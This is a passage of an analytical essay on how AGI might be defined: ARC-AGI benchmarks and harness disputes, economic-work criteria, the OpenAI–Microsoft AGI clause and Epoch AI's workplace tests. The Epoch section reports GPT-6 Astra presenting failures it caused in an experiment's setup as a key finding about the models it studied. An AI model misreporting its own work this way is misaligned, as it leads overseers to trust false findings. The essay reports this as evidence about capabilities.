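Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. Leaving out the averaging over different courses of training, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

*Value* is how much we care about the task, and *skill* is the level the system reaches. *Priors* measure how much of a solution is already in the system before training, and *experience* measures how much relevant new information it receives during training. A slow learner accumulates more experience than a fast one before reaching the same skill, because it needs the same information several times.

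*Generalization difficulty* measures how far the training falls short of what the test requires. It is based on how much would have to be added to or changed in the shortest program that gets every training example right to make it work on the test. If nothing has to change, the difficulty is zero and the system earns no credit for the task. In Chollet's example, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but fails when the next point, −0.1, turns out to be true. A longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The shortest program that fits the training examples isn't always the best one for the test, because preparing for unfamiliar cases takes extra information.

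Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. They would score the same on a test of skill alone, but the formula gives the faster learner a higher ratio. If the faster learner needs experience of 0.4, its ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1, while a slower learner that needs experience of 2.4 has a ratio of 0.5/(0.1 + 2.4) = 0.2.

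Chollet's formula can't be computed either, because he measures priors, experience and difficulty with Kolmogorov complexity. Its practical use is in guiding test design. A test should use tasks that the system's developers could not have anticipated, limit the knowledge those tasks require, and count how much practice the system needs.

Some critics accept the measure but not the claim that it captures intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, calls efficient learning a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Kei-Sing Ng (not the Andrew Ng who proposed the Turing-AGI Test) goes further in *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), treating speed of learning as a separate dimension. If a language model answers every question in some field correctly and its developers then freeze it so that it can't change, Ng says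 it is still intelligent in that field.

The disagreement depends partly on what the definition is for. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task is the goal. Learning matters when nobody can list the tasks in advance, which is the situation the word "general" seems meant to cover.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule. The tasks draw only on "core knowledge" that people have from birth or soon after, such as the idea that objects persist, a sense of small numbers and basic geometry. This restriction is meant to control for priors, since neither a person nor a machine should start with much other knowledge that helps.

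Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains the tests and runs competitions. It has replaced the test twice.

| Version | Format | What it added | Early top score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Coloured grids | | About 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Coloured grids | Several interacting rules, difficulty calibrated on people | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% |
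| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games | Exploring, finding the goal, planning | 0.5% (at launch) | 100% |

For about five years, models did poorly on the first version even as they became much larger. Systems that reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, then made rapid progress. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a successor in which near-trivial methods can solve fewer of the tasks. People take about 30 seconds on a typical task from the first version and about five minutes on one from the second.

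Developers then found a way to train models for these tests too. A model can generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize says it suspects that this happened, deliberately or not. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although nobody had told it the code or named the test.

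### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the keys do, what the objects do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

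The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. A player pressing keys at random should almost never win, except on the easy opening levels.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. In all, 486 people took part, and a successful attempt typically lasted about eight minutes.

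ARC Prize sums this up by saying that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. That is true of the testers collectively, but it doesn't mean a typical person would score 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

Scores depend on the number of moves, including those spent exploring. For each level, the examiners divide a human baseline by the system's number of moves and square the result:

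level score = (human moves / system's moves)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished the level. A system's score on a level is the ratio of the baseline to its own number of moves, squared. A system that takes twice the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 1 percent. A system that finished every level with 26 percent more moves than the baseline would score only about 63 percent overall. Later levels carry more weight, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline.

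Counting moves is a sensible way to measure experience, since each move reveals something new about the game. But Chollet's denominator also includes priors. The examiners try to control these through the design of the games, and don't measure what a particular model already knew. A system can also reason for an hour before each move without losing points, although ARC Prize reports the cost of a run next to its score.

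### What counts as the system

At launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness.

ARC Prize had originally wanted no harness in its official results, because a harness can contain its designers' insights into particular games, and a high score then partly reflects those insights. For example, researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at a few of the public games. It raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one variant of a game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it.

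In July, OpenAI complained about a different problem. The official harness discarded the private reasoning that OpenAI's models do before each move. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

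Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings, but thought this tolerable if the settings and costs are public. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results under both the standard harness, which now lets a model keep notes, and the "Provider Adapter", which also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

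| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More reasoning per move helped a lot with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, where even medium effort scored far higher than the best standard run. One plausible explanation is that Astra could already work the games out, but spent much of its effort under the standard harness working them out again.

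For a definition based on learning, the higher score seems more relevant, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust it. The model's parameters are frozen, so it can keep what it learns about a game only in its context, and deleting text from the context removes what it has learned. Few people would judge how fast a chess student learns by erasing the student's memory after each move and leaving only a notepad.

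The standard score is still useful for comparing models, because every model gets the same interface. The adapter score suits claims about the product that customers can buy. A workable rule is to count a harness as part of the system if its makers built it without knowledge of the test and use it unchanged for other work. OpenAI's two settings would count under this rule, but the Duke harness would not.

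Other cases are harder to classify. Strands Agents, a project that makes software for running AI agents, reported that its general-purpose harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. If both scores come from the same games and nobody adjusted the harness to suit those games, that would be strong evidence that the model already had the ability.

Even the adapter preserves only what a model learns during a game, whereas the memory tests in *A Definition of AGI* check what a system retains after days of other experience. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of fast learning over a short period, but it doesn't show that a system could learn a job over several months.

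### Whether a perfect score would be AGI

By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The models reached these scores sooner than Chollet had expected. In February, according to a post quoted in intenex's Hacker News thread, he predicted that the test would last about a year and warned that scores would rise quickly if the big companies targeted it.

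ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games test only a small sample of those skills, leaving out language, physical work, dealing with other people and anything that takes longer than half an hour to learn. A system could therefore score 100 percent on the games and still not be an AGI by ARC Prize's definition.

OpenAI's critics may see this as caution, while its supporters may see it as changing the standard once models meet it. A user in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that models would score highly, that Chollet would then say companies had gamed the test, and that ARC-AGI-4 would follow.

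The accusation is unfair because ARC Prize had said beforehand that it would replace beaten tests, and had not promised that beating ARC-AGI-3 would mean AGI. In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The ARC-AGI-3 paper, published months before Astra, calls the remaining gap "definitionally a moving target". ARC Prize's testing policy provides for a new version roughly every year, partly because questions leak as companies' models take the test.

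Though consistent, this criterion has serious flaws. Nobody can verify that a system has met it, because a failure to find more tasks might only mean that the designers ran out of ideas or money. "Easy for people" is also a loose standard, since ARC-AGI-3 could include a game that eight out of ten testers failed to finish. A future system might not count as AGI because of a game that most people can't finish either. ARC Prize could fix much of this by announcing in advance how large a search it would carry out, what share of people must succeed at a task, and how many such tasks a system may fail.

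Companies may also have raised their scores by training on similar games. ARC Prize tries to discount systems trained on imitations of its games, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Keeping the test games private makes memorising the answers much harder, but it doesn't rule out heavy practice on similar ones. Results from some smaller models suggest how misleading such practice can be. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Either ARC-AGI-1 no longer measures much learning, or it measures a kind that doesn't carry over to games.

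If intelligence is defined as the ability to learn, any test of it soon goes out of date, because a task is new to a system only until its developers start preparing for it. Examiners therefore need a continuing supply of new tasks, even though the definition can stay the same for decades.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, agree that learning is what matters but want to drop the word "general". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at what evolution required of them, such as moving around and recognising objects, and don't notice the many things they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, plays badly by the standard of an ordinary chess program, and we call him good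 only because we compare him with other people.

Chollet had made a similar point in 2019. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points almost at a glance, but they do worse than a very simple program at finding the longest route. He concluded that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, a description that Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms.

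They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the goal instead. An SAI can learn to outdo humans at anything important that humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones in practice, because a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them on fewer tasks.

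Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The reply rebuts the claim that humans can learn anything, but "general" rarely means "universal". A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every possible illness. Most definitions of AGI require breadth across human tasks, which a system can have without being able to solve every conceivable problem.

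Their criticism of Legg and Hutter is also weaker than it looks. They call universal intelligence infeasible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats the others when performance is averaged over all possible problems. That average counts every problem equally, including patternless ones where there is nothing to learn. Legg and Hutter's formula gives far more weight to simple environments, so some agents can do much better than others. The formula also scores agents on a scale and doesn't require any of them to do well in every environment.

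The more useful part of the proposal is its emphasis on speed. Goldfeder and colleagues think that definitions based on learning have an obvious measure, while definitions based on performance require an ever-growing list of benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the measure is less obvious. Its designers had to supply new tasks, decide whether to measure speed in moves, hours or computing costs, and decide whether a model could keep its reasoning between moves.

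SAI also needs a list of tasks, because someone has to decide which tasks are "important". Goldfeder and colleagues don't say how to decide. One common answer is to count any task that people will pay for.

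## The case for defining AGI by economic work

If AGI is defined by every task that people will pay for, the list of tasks already exists. The labour market has sorted the work into jobs and put a wage on each. AI can be compared with the people who do those jobs now, and employers already judge the results every day.

Many people care about AGI because of how it would affect jobs, incomes and the power of those who own the machines. If a machine can keep a firm's books and deal with its customers, the firm no longer needs to pay people to do that work. For people with these concerns, it hardly matters whether the machine remembers things as humans do or learns a game in as few moves.

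A definition based on work is also harder to satisfy by training a model for a test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe that AI keeps mastering new benchmarks while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly. They suggest that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Training a model to do real jobs is legitimate under a work-based definition, because the ability to do those jobs is what the definition measures.

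### The charter definition, clause by clause

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An examiner applying this definition would have to interpret almost every word.

"Highly autonomous" has to allow some supervision. A junior accountant has a manager who checks the accounts, and we still say the accountant does the job. But if the manager has to redo half the accounts, the manager is doing part of the job too. The charter doesn't specify how much supervision is allowed.

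The plural "systems" could mean that each system outperforms humans at most work, or that a collection of systems does so together. Under the second reading, a thousand narrow programs, one for each occupation, would qualify. The word "general" favours the first reading, but a careful definition would state that a single system must do most of the work better than humans.

"Outperform" seems to exclude a tie, but how it applies is less clear when a machine is better in one respect and worse in another. A translation program might make slightly more mistakes than a professional translator and cost a hundredth as much. Many customers would prefer the program, but a publisher of poetry would not. The charter does not mention cost, so it leaves open whether being cheaper counts as performing better.

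"Economically valuable" work need not be paid. A parent who looks after a toddler at home does valuable work for no wage, and a nanny does the same work for money. If only paid work counts, what an AGI has to be able to do depends on whether parents hire nannies or look after their children themselves.

OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude physical work, and on a plain reading roofing and nursing count as economically valuable because people pay for them. GDPval, a benchmark that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built to measure economically valuable work, leaves physical work out. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, but its tasks are all digital knowledge work, supplied by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. When the benchmark came out, the best models were approaching the experts' quality on these tasks.

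OpenAI has also defined AGI without mentioning work. A 2024 copy of its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". An AI system that gives brilliant advice but can't finish a project unaided might meet that definition but not the one in OpenAI's charter.

### What "most" could mean

The charter requires "most" of the work but doesn't specify how to measure that share. An examiner could count tasks, hours or wages, and a hypothetical economy shows how much the result depends on this choice.

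| Kind of work | Tasks on the list | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Total weekly wages | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 20 | 100 | $80 | $8,000 | Yes |
| Office work | 40 | 300 | $30 | $9,000 | Yes |
| Care | 15 | 200 | $25 | $5,000 | No |
| Building, cooking and cleaning | 25 | 400 | $20 | $8,000 | No |
| **Total** | **100** | **1,000** | | **$30,000** | |

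The system outperforms people at 60 percent of the tasks, which account for 57 percent of the wages but only 40 percent of the hours. If "most" means more than half, the system is an AGI when work is measured by tasks or wages, but not when it is measured by hours.

Leaving out physical work would raise the system's score to 100 percent on all three measures. Adding 500 hours of unpaid childcare and housework, valued at $20 an hour, would instead lower its share by wages to $17,000 out of $40,000, or about 43 percent, so it would fail by that measure as well. Nobody can settle whether a real system such as GPT-6 Astra meets the charter definition without first making these choices.

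Weighting by hours shows how much of people's working lives a machine could take over, while weighting by wages shows how much income is at stake. But with wages, a system could stop counting as an AGI because it lowered the pay for the work it does. If competition from the system halves the pay for software and office work, that work is worth $8,500 out of a new total of $21,500, and the system's share drops to 40 percent. Using wages from a fixed year, such as 2018, would prevent this.

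Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, at least states a weighting and a threshold. According to *Pathways to AGI*, an AI agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and would say it has arrived when AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The system in the table could reach that threshold if employers were willing to hire it.

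Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose a benchmark's subjects by their share of GDP, because the impact of AI is so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the best models, but it doesn't measure whether a system can do *most* valuable work, because the fields were chosen for how useful advanced AI would be in them.

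### A definition that carried legal rights

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave the word "AGI" legal consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The clause was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*.

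For the reasons above, a court could hardly have applied the charter definition to such a clause. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete criterion in 2023. According to the report, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the companies added this criterion to a definition much like the charter's. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

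Profit is a poor measure of generality. A successful drug or an advertising business could earn $100 billion with no intelligence in the product. A machine that could do every job might earn its makers very little if three competitors had one too and prices fell to the cost of electricity. *Pathways to AGI* adds that nobody had specified how a system "generates" profit, and that a threshold with financial consequences may reward delay and vagueness about what systems can do.

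The companies needed a trigger that both sides would recognise, not a theory of intelligence. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares their problem with others in finance. Catastrophe bonds, which shift the cost of disasters to investors, have moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place, because people argue less about wind speed than about total insurance losses. Similarly, a company that buys an experimental drug may promise a further payment if regulators approve the drug by a certain date. Profits already earned would be a trigger of this kind, but the *ability* to earn them is not, because somebody has to forecast the earnings and the other side can dispute the forecast.

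In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced the agreement without naming the panel's members or the standard they would apply. Much still depended on their verdict, though less than before, because Microsoft would now keep its rights to models and products even after AGI. A declaration would have helped OpenAI by ending Microsoft's exclusivity and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, so it made sense not to let OpenAI decide alone.

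The heads of both companies meanwhile played down the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, two months before the deal.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. The table compares the terms that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April with the terms from October 2025.

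| Right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Any cloud, with new products normally first on Microsoft's |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" |
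| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause is dead. He is very likely right about the payments and the exclusivity, which now depend on dates. His reading is less certain for the rights to research methods, because the April announcement doesn't cover them and the full contract is not public.

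The companies may have had commercial reasons for the change, unrelated to definitions. Still, they had billions of dollars at stake and every reason to be precise, and they tried a profit threshold, then a panel of experts, and finally tied the payments to a date. OpenAI also seems to be relying on the term less in general. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in April focus less on a future AGI than the charter did.

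### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The wording of a definition can affect forecasts as well as contracts. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers two versions of a question about when machines would be able to do people's work. In one, they asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, they asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable by the same standard. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

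These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, attributes the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have assumed this, but Grace and colleagues had told them in both versions to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the wording doesn't explain the gap.

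More likely, the two words bring different things to mind. "Task" suggests something self-contained, like transcribing a recording, while "occupation" suggests a surgeon or a head teacher, including the judgment and responsibility that nobody writes down as a task. If so, the researchers asked about tasks left out part of what they would have included in a job. A definition of AGI that lists tasks could leave out the same part.

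The gap had been wider a year earlier, when the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. In the 2023 survey, the task date came 13 years sooner and the occupation date 48 years sooner. That survey was still the latest large one of its kind when RAND wrote in early 2026, but its respondents had seen none of the systems that people now argue about, so the dates are mostly of historical interest. The inconsistency matters more, because it shows that experts can disagree with one another by decades over what looks like a small change in wording.

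### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

One way to include the unwritten parts of a job is to give an AI real work from an organisation and hold it to the same standard as employees. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, did this in 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as staff do.

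Epoch graded each result on the points it would check in an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

Epoch is not necessarily 65 percent of the way to automation, because the models may have earned their points on the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models. A research assistant who made that mistake would have wasted the time it took to run the experiment and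 might also have led someone to believe a false finding.

A partly correct result can still be useful. If a person needs ten hours to write an article and three to repair a machine's draft, the draft saves seven hours. The saving disappears if finding the mistakes takes as long as writing the article. Neither case fits the charter's description, since "highly autonomous" systems would not need a person to repair their work.

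Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82 percent to GPT-6.2 Astra's 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

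The verdict of "none on any task" is less damning than it sounds, because Epoch had already taken a basic charting task off the list. Epoch removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a list drops each task once AI can do it, AI will always fail at most of the remaining tasks. With the charting task included, the verdict would probably have been "one" instead of "none".

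The tasks also come from a single small employer that chose them, so they can't support an estimate for the whole economy. But they are good evidence against the narrower claim that current systems can take over most desk jobs without supervision, because they involve written, computer-based research, which should suit language models far better than roofing does.

Models score higher on other tests of professional work. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scored 75.5 percent on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Mercor's scoring differs from Epoch's, so the percentages aren't comparable. The tasks differ as well. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that experts devised the tasks for Mercor's benchmark and for GDPval, while the Remote Labor Index is more realistic because its projects come from real jobs. An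 expert writing a test task has to decide what the finished work should look like and which files are relevant, and working that out is often the difficult part of a real job.

### Price, law and adoption

A common objection to defining AGI by work is that whether a machine does a job depends on more than its ability. A law may require a licensed doctor to sign a prescription, however good the machine's diagnosis. Customers may want a human therapist, and a company may take years to reorganise around a tool it could have used from the first day.

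This objection is decisive against definitions that measure outcomes, such as profits earned or jobs lost. If a government banned AI from medicine, no system would become less capable, but the ban would count as a step away from AGI under a definition based on jobs lost. The charter avoids this problem because its definition depends on whether systems outperform humans, not on whether they have replaced them. The later version of Nilsson's employment test also avoids it, because it required only the ability to automate a job.

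Price is more difficult, because it seems to be part of the ability. Kan and colleagues point out that many tasks already don't justify paying for a model as expensive as Fable 5.2. Suppose a system keeps accounts as well as a bookkeeper and costs $15 an hour to run. It would save money where bookkeepers earn $25 an hour, but not where they earn $5. If "outperform" includes cost, the same system can qualify in one country and not in another, or start to qualify because electricity became cheaper. If it excludes cost, a system that costs a million dollars per invoice could qualify. Capping the cost at the local wage would rule out that system, but whether a system qualifies would still depend on the country.

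Adoption figures can also overstate what AI can do. For *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, Epoch AI asked US workers whether AI now does all or nearly all of some task that their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten tasks, most often data analysis. This shows that AI has taken over some tasks, but Epoch AI cautions that it doesn't necessarily mean anyone has lost a whole job. It also doesn't show that AI does the work better, since people often accept a worse result if it is quick and nearly free.

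When AI has smaller economic effects than its test scores suggest, either the systems can't yet do the work, or they can and something else is holding them back. Epoch AI's experience with its own work helps distinguish the two. No law stops Epoch from automating its charts and articles, and its staff know the models well. They handed over much of the charting once a model could do it, but kept the other tasks because the results weren't good enough. For that kind of work, at least, lack of ability explains more than slow adoption does. The explanation might be different for a hospital or a bank, where regulation and old software can slow adoption.

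## The objection that intelligence is too poorly understood to define

Some critics think nobody understands intelligence well enough to call a system an artificial general *intelligence*. Epoch AI could tell whether a chart was good enough to publish without a theory of intelligence, but calling the system that drew it intelligent is a further claim. If the critics are right, a longer and more careful definition would only make a muddled idea look precise.

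### Seventy definitions

In 1986, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen prominent psychologists to define intelligence and got somewhat different answers, as Chollet notes. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Among the psychologists, Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, Edwin Boring as whatever intelligence tests measure, and Howard Gardner as the ability to solve problems or create products that a culture values. The AI researcher Roger Schank defined it as getting better over time.

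These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A language model frozen after training might do very well by Terman's definition, but it fails Schank's completely because it never gets better.

Legg and Hutter nevertheless think it is too pessimistic to conclude that nobody can define intelligence. They find three recurring features in existing definitions: an agent interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these in the one-sentence definition behind their formula for universal intelligence. This combination is less neutral than it looks, because half of the 18 definitions by AI researchers contain the word "goal" but only two of the 35 by psychologists do, although a few others mention ends or purposes. Somebody who started from the psychologists' definitions might have put learning or abstract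 thought at the centre instead.

The list has not made the subject easy to discuss, either. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) drew on it for a survey and found that researchers had difficulty considering even a small set of criteria.

A word can be useful even if it has many competing definitions. Biologists have never agreed on one definition of "species", but they all count lions and tigers as separate species. Disagreement over a definition does harm when it affects how people classify the cases they care about, as it does with current AI systems.

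### Whether there is one thing to define

Melanie Mitchell questions whether "AGI" names anything coherent. In *Debates on the Nature of Artificial General Intelligence*, a *Science* essay, Mitchell (2024) writes that cognitive scientists have no rigorous definition of general intelligence and don't agree on how far humans have it. Most would deny that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers could turn up. They see it as a combination of general and specialised abilities, mostly adapted to a particular evolutionary niche. Human intelligence also depends on having a body and emotions, and on living among other people.

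Mitchell adds that predictions about AGI rest largely on intuition, which has a poor record in AI. Scholars wrongly expected chess, translation and conversation each to require general human-level intelligence.

Events since 2024 weaken one part of this critique and support another. Language models with no body have produced new mathematics and won unfamiliar games, so at least some of what people call thinking seems to work without a body. But the same models remain much worse at other tasks, as we would expect if intelligence is a bundle of abilities.

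*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that psychologists who study human testing have a precise definition of general intelligence, the general factor *g*, and that the debate about AI has largely ignored it. However, *g* establishes less than its name suggests. One criticism that Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) review in *Unsocial Intelligence* is that factor analysis can show only that a common cause is possible, because other causes could produce the same scores.

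*On the Measure of a Model* traces the discussion of general intelligence to a controversy about a century ago between Charles Spearman, who proposed *g*, and Godfrey Thomson. Thomson argued instead that each test draws on many small, independent abilities. If two tests share some of these abilities, their scores will correlate even if no general ability exists. Whichever explanation is right, *g* is a pattern in the scores of many test-takers, so it doesn't specify what a machine must be able to do to count as generally intelligent.

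### Words that also express approval

Better psychology might resolve these doubts, but there is an argument that no evidence would end the dispute. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie examined terms such as "art", "democracy" and "a Christian life", whose use people dispute endlessly and with respectable reasons. The reasons never settle the matter because the words also express approval. Calling a country democratic is usually praise, so people who most value majority rule and people who most value active participation each want the word to mean what they value.

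Gallie illustrates this with an invented sport, something like skittles. It has no points or official judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters can point to real merits in its play, and no rule sets how much each merit counts.

Applying Gallie's seven conditions to "general intelligence" gives a mixed result.

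| Condition | Does "general intelligence" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits somebody with a valued achievement | Yes, since calling a person or machine intelligent is normally praise |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as memory, reasoning and learning |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes |
| What counts can change in ways nobody can predict | Yes, as happened with chess |
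| Each side knows that others contest its use of the word | Mostly |
| All sides accept the authority of the same original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the sides helps to sustain or develop the achievement | Possibly |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar point about the first condition. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health, because calling something intelligent both describes and evaluates it.

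Gallie's condition that there be an original example is the difficult one to meet. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general, and Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't refer to humans. Aguilera Briones leaves this condition open and predicts, from the partial fit with Gallie's conditions, that evidence about capabilities won't end the dispute by itself. Evnine (2014), however, argues in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* that the shared example is the key to Gallie's whole theory.

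Gallie uses the last two conditions to separate an essentially contested concept from a merely confused one. If one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and they have no common model of good play, they may be playing different games. The same may be true of "AGI". Two people can agree that GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar games quickly and can't do Epoch AI's research tasks unsupervised, and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI. If they have no shared example in mind, they could settle the disagreement by using two different terms.

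If the concept is essentially contested, separate terms won't end the argument, because people will keep competing for the prestigious one. A prescribed definition can still work for those who adopt it. Sports leagues, for example, award the title on points, and supporters can still argue that another team played better.

### Thermometers before a theory of heat

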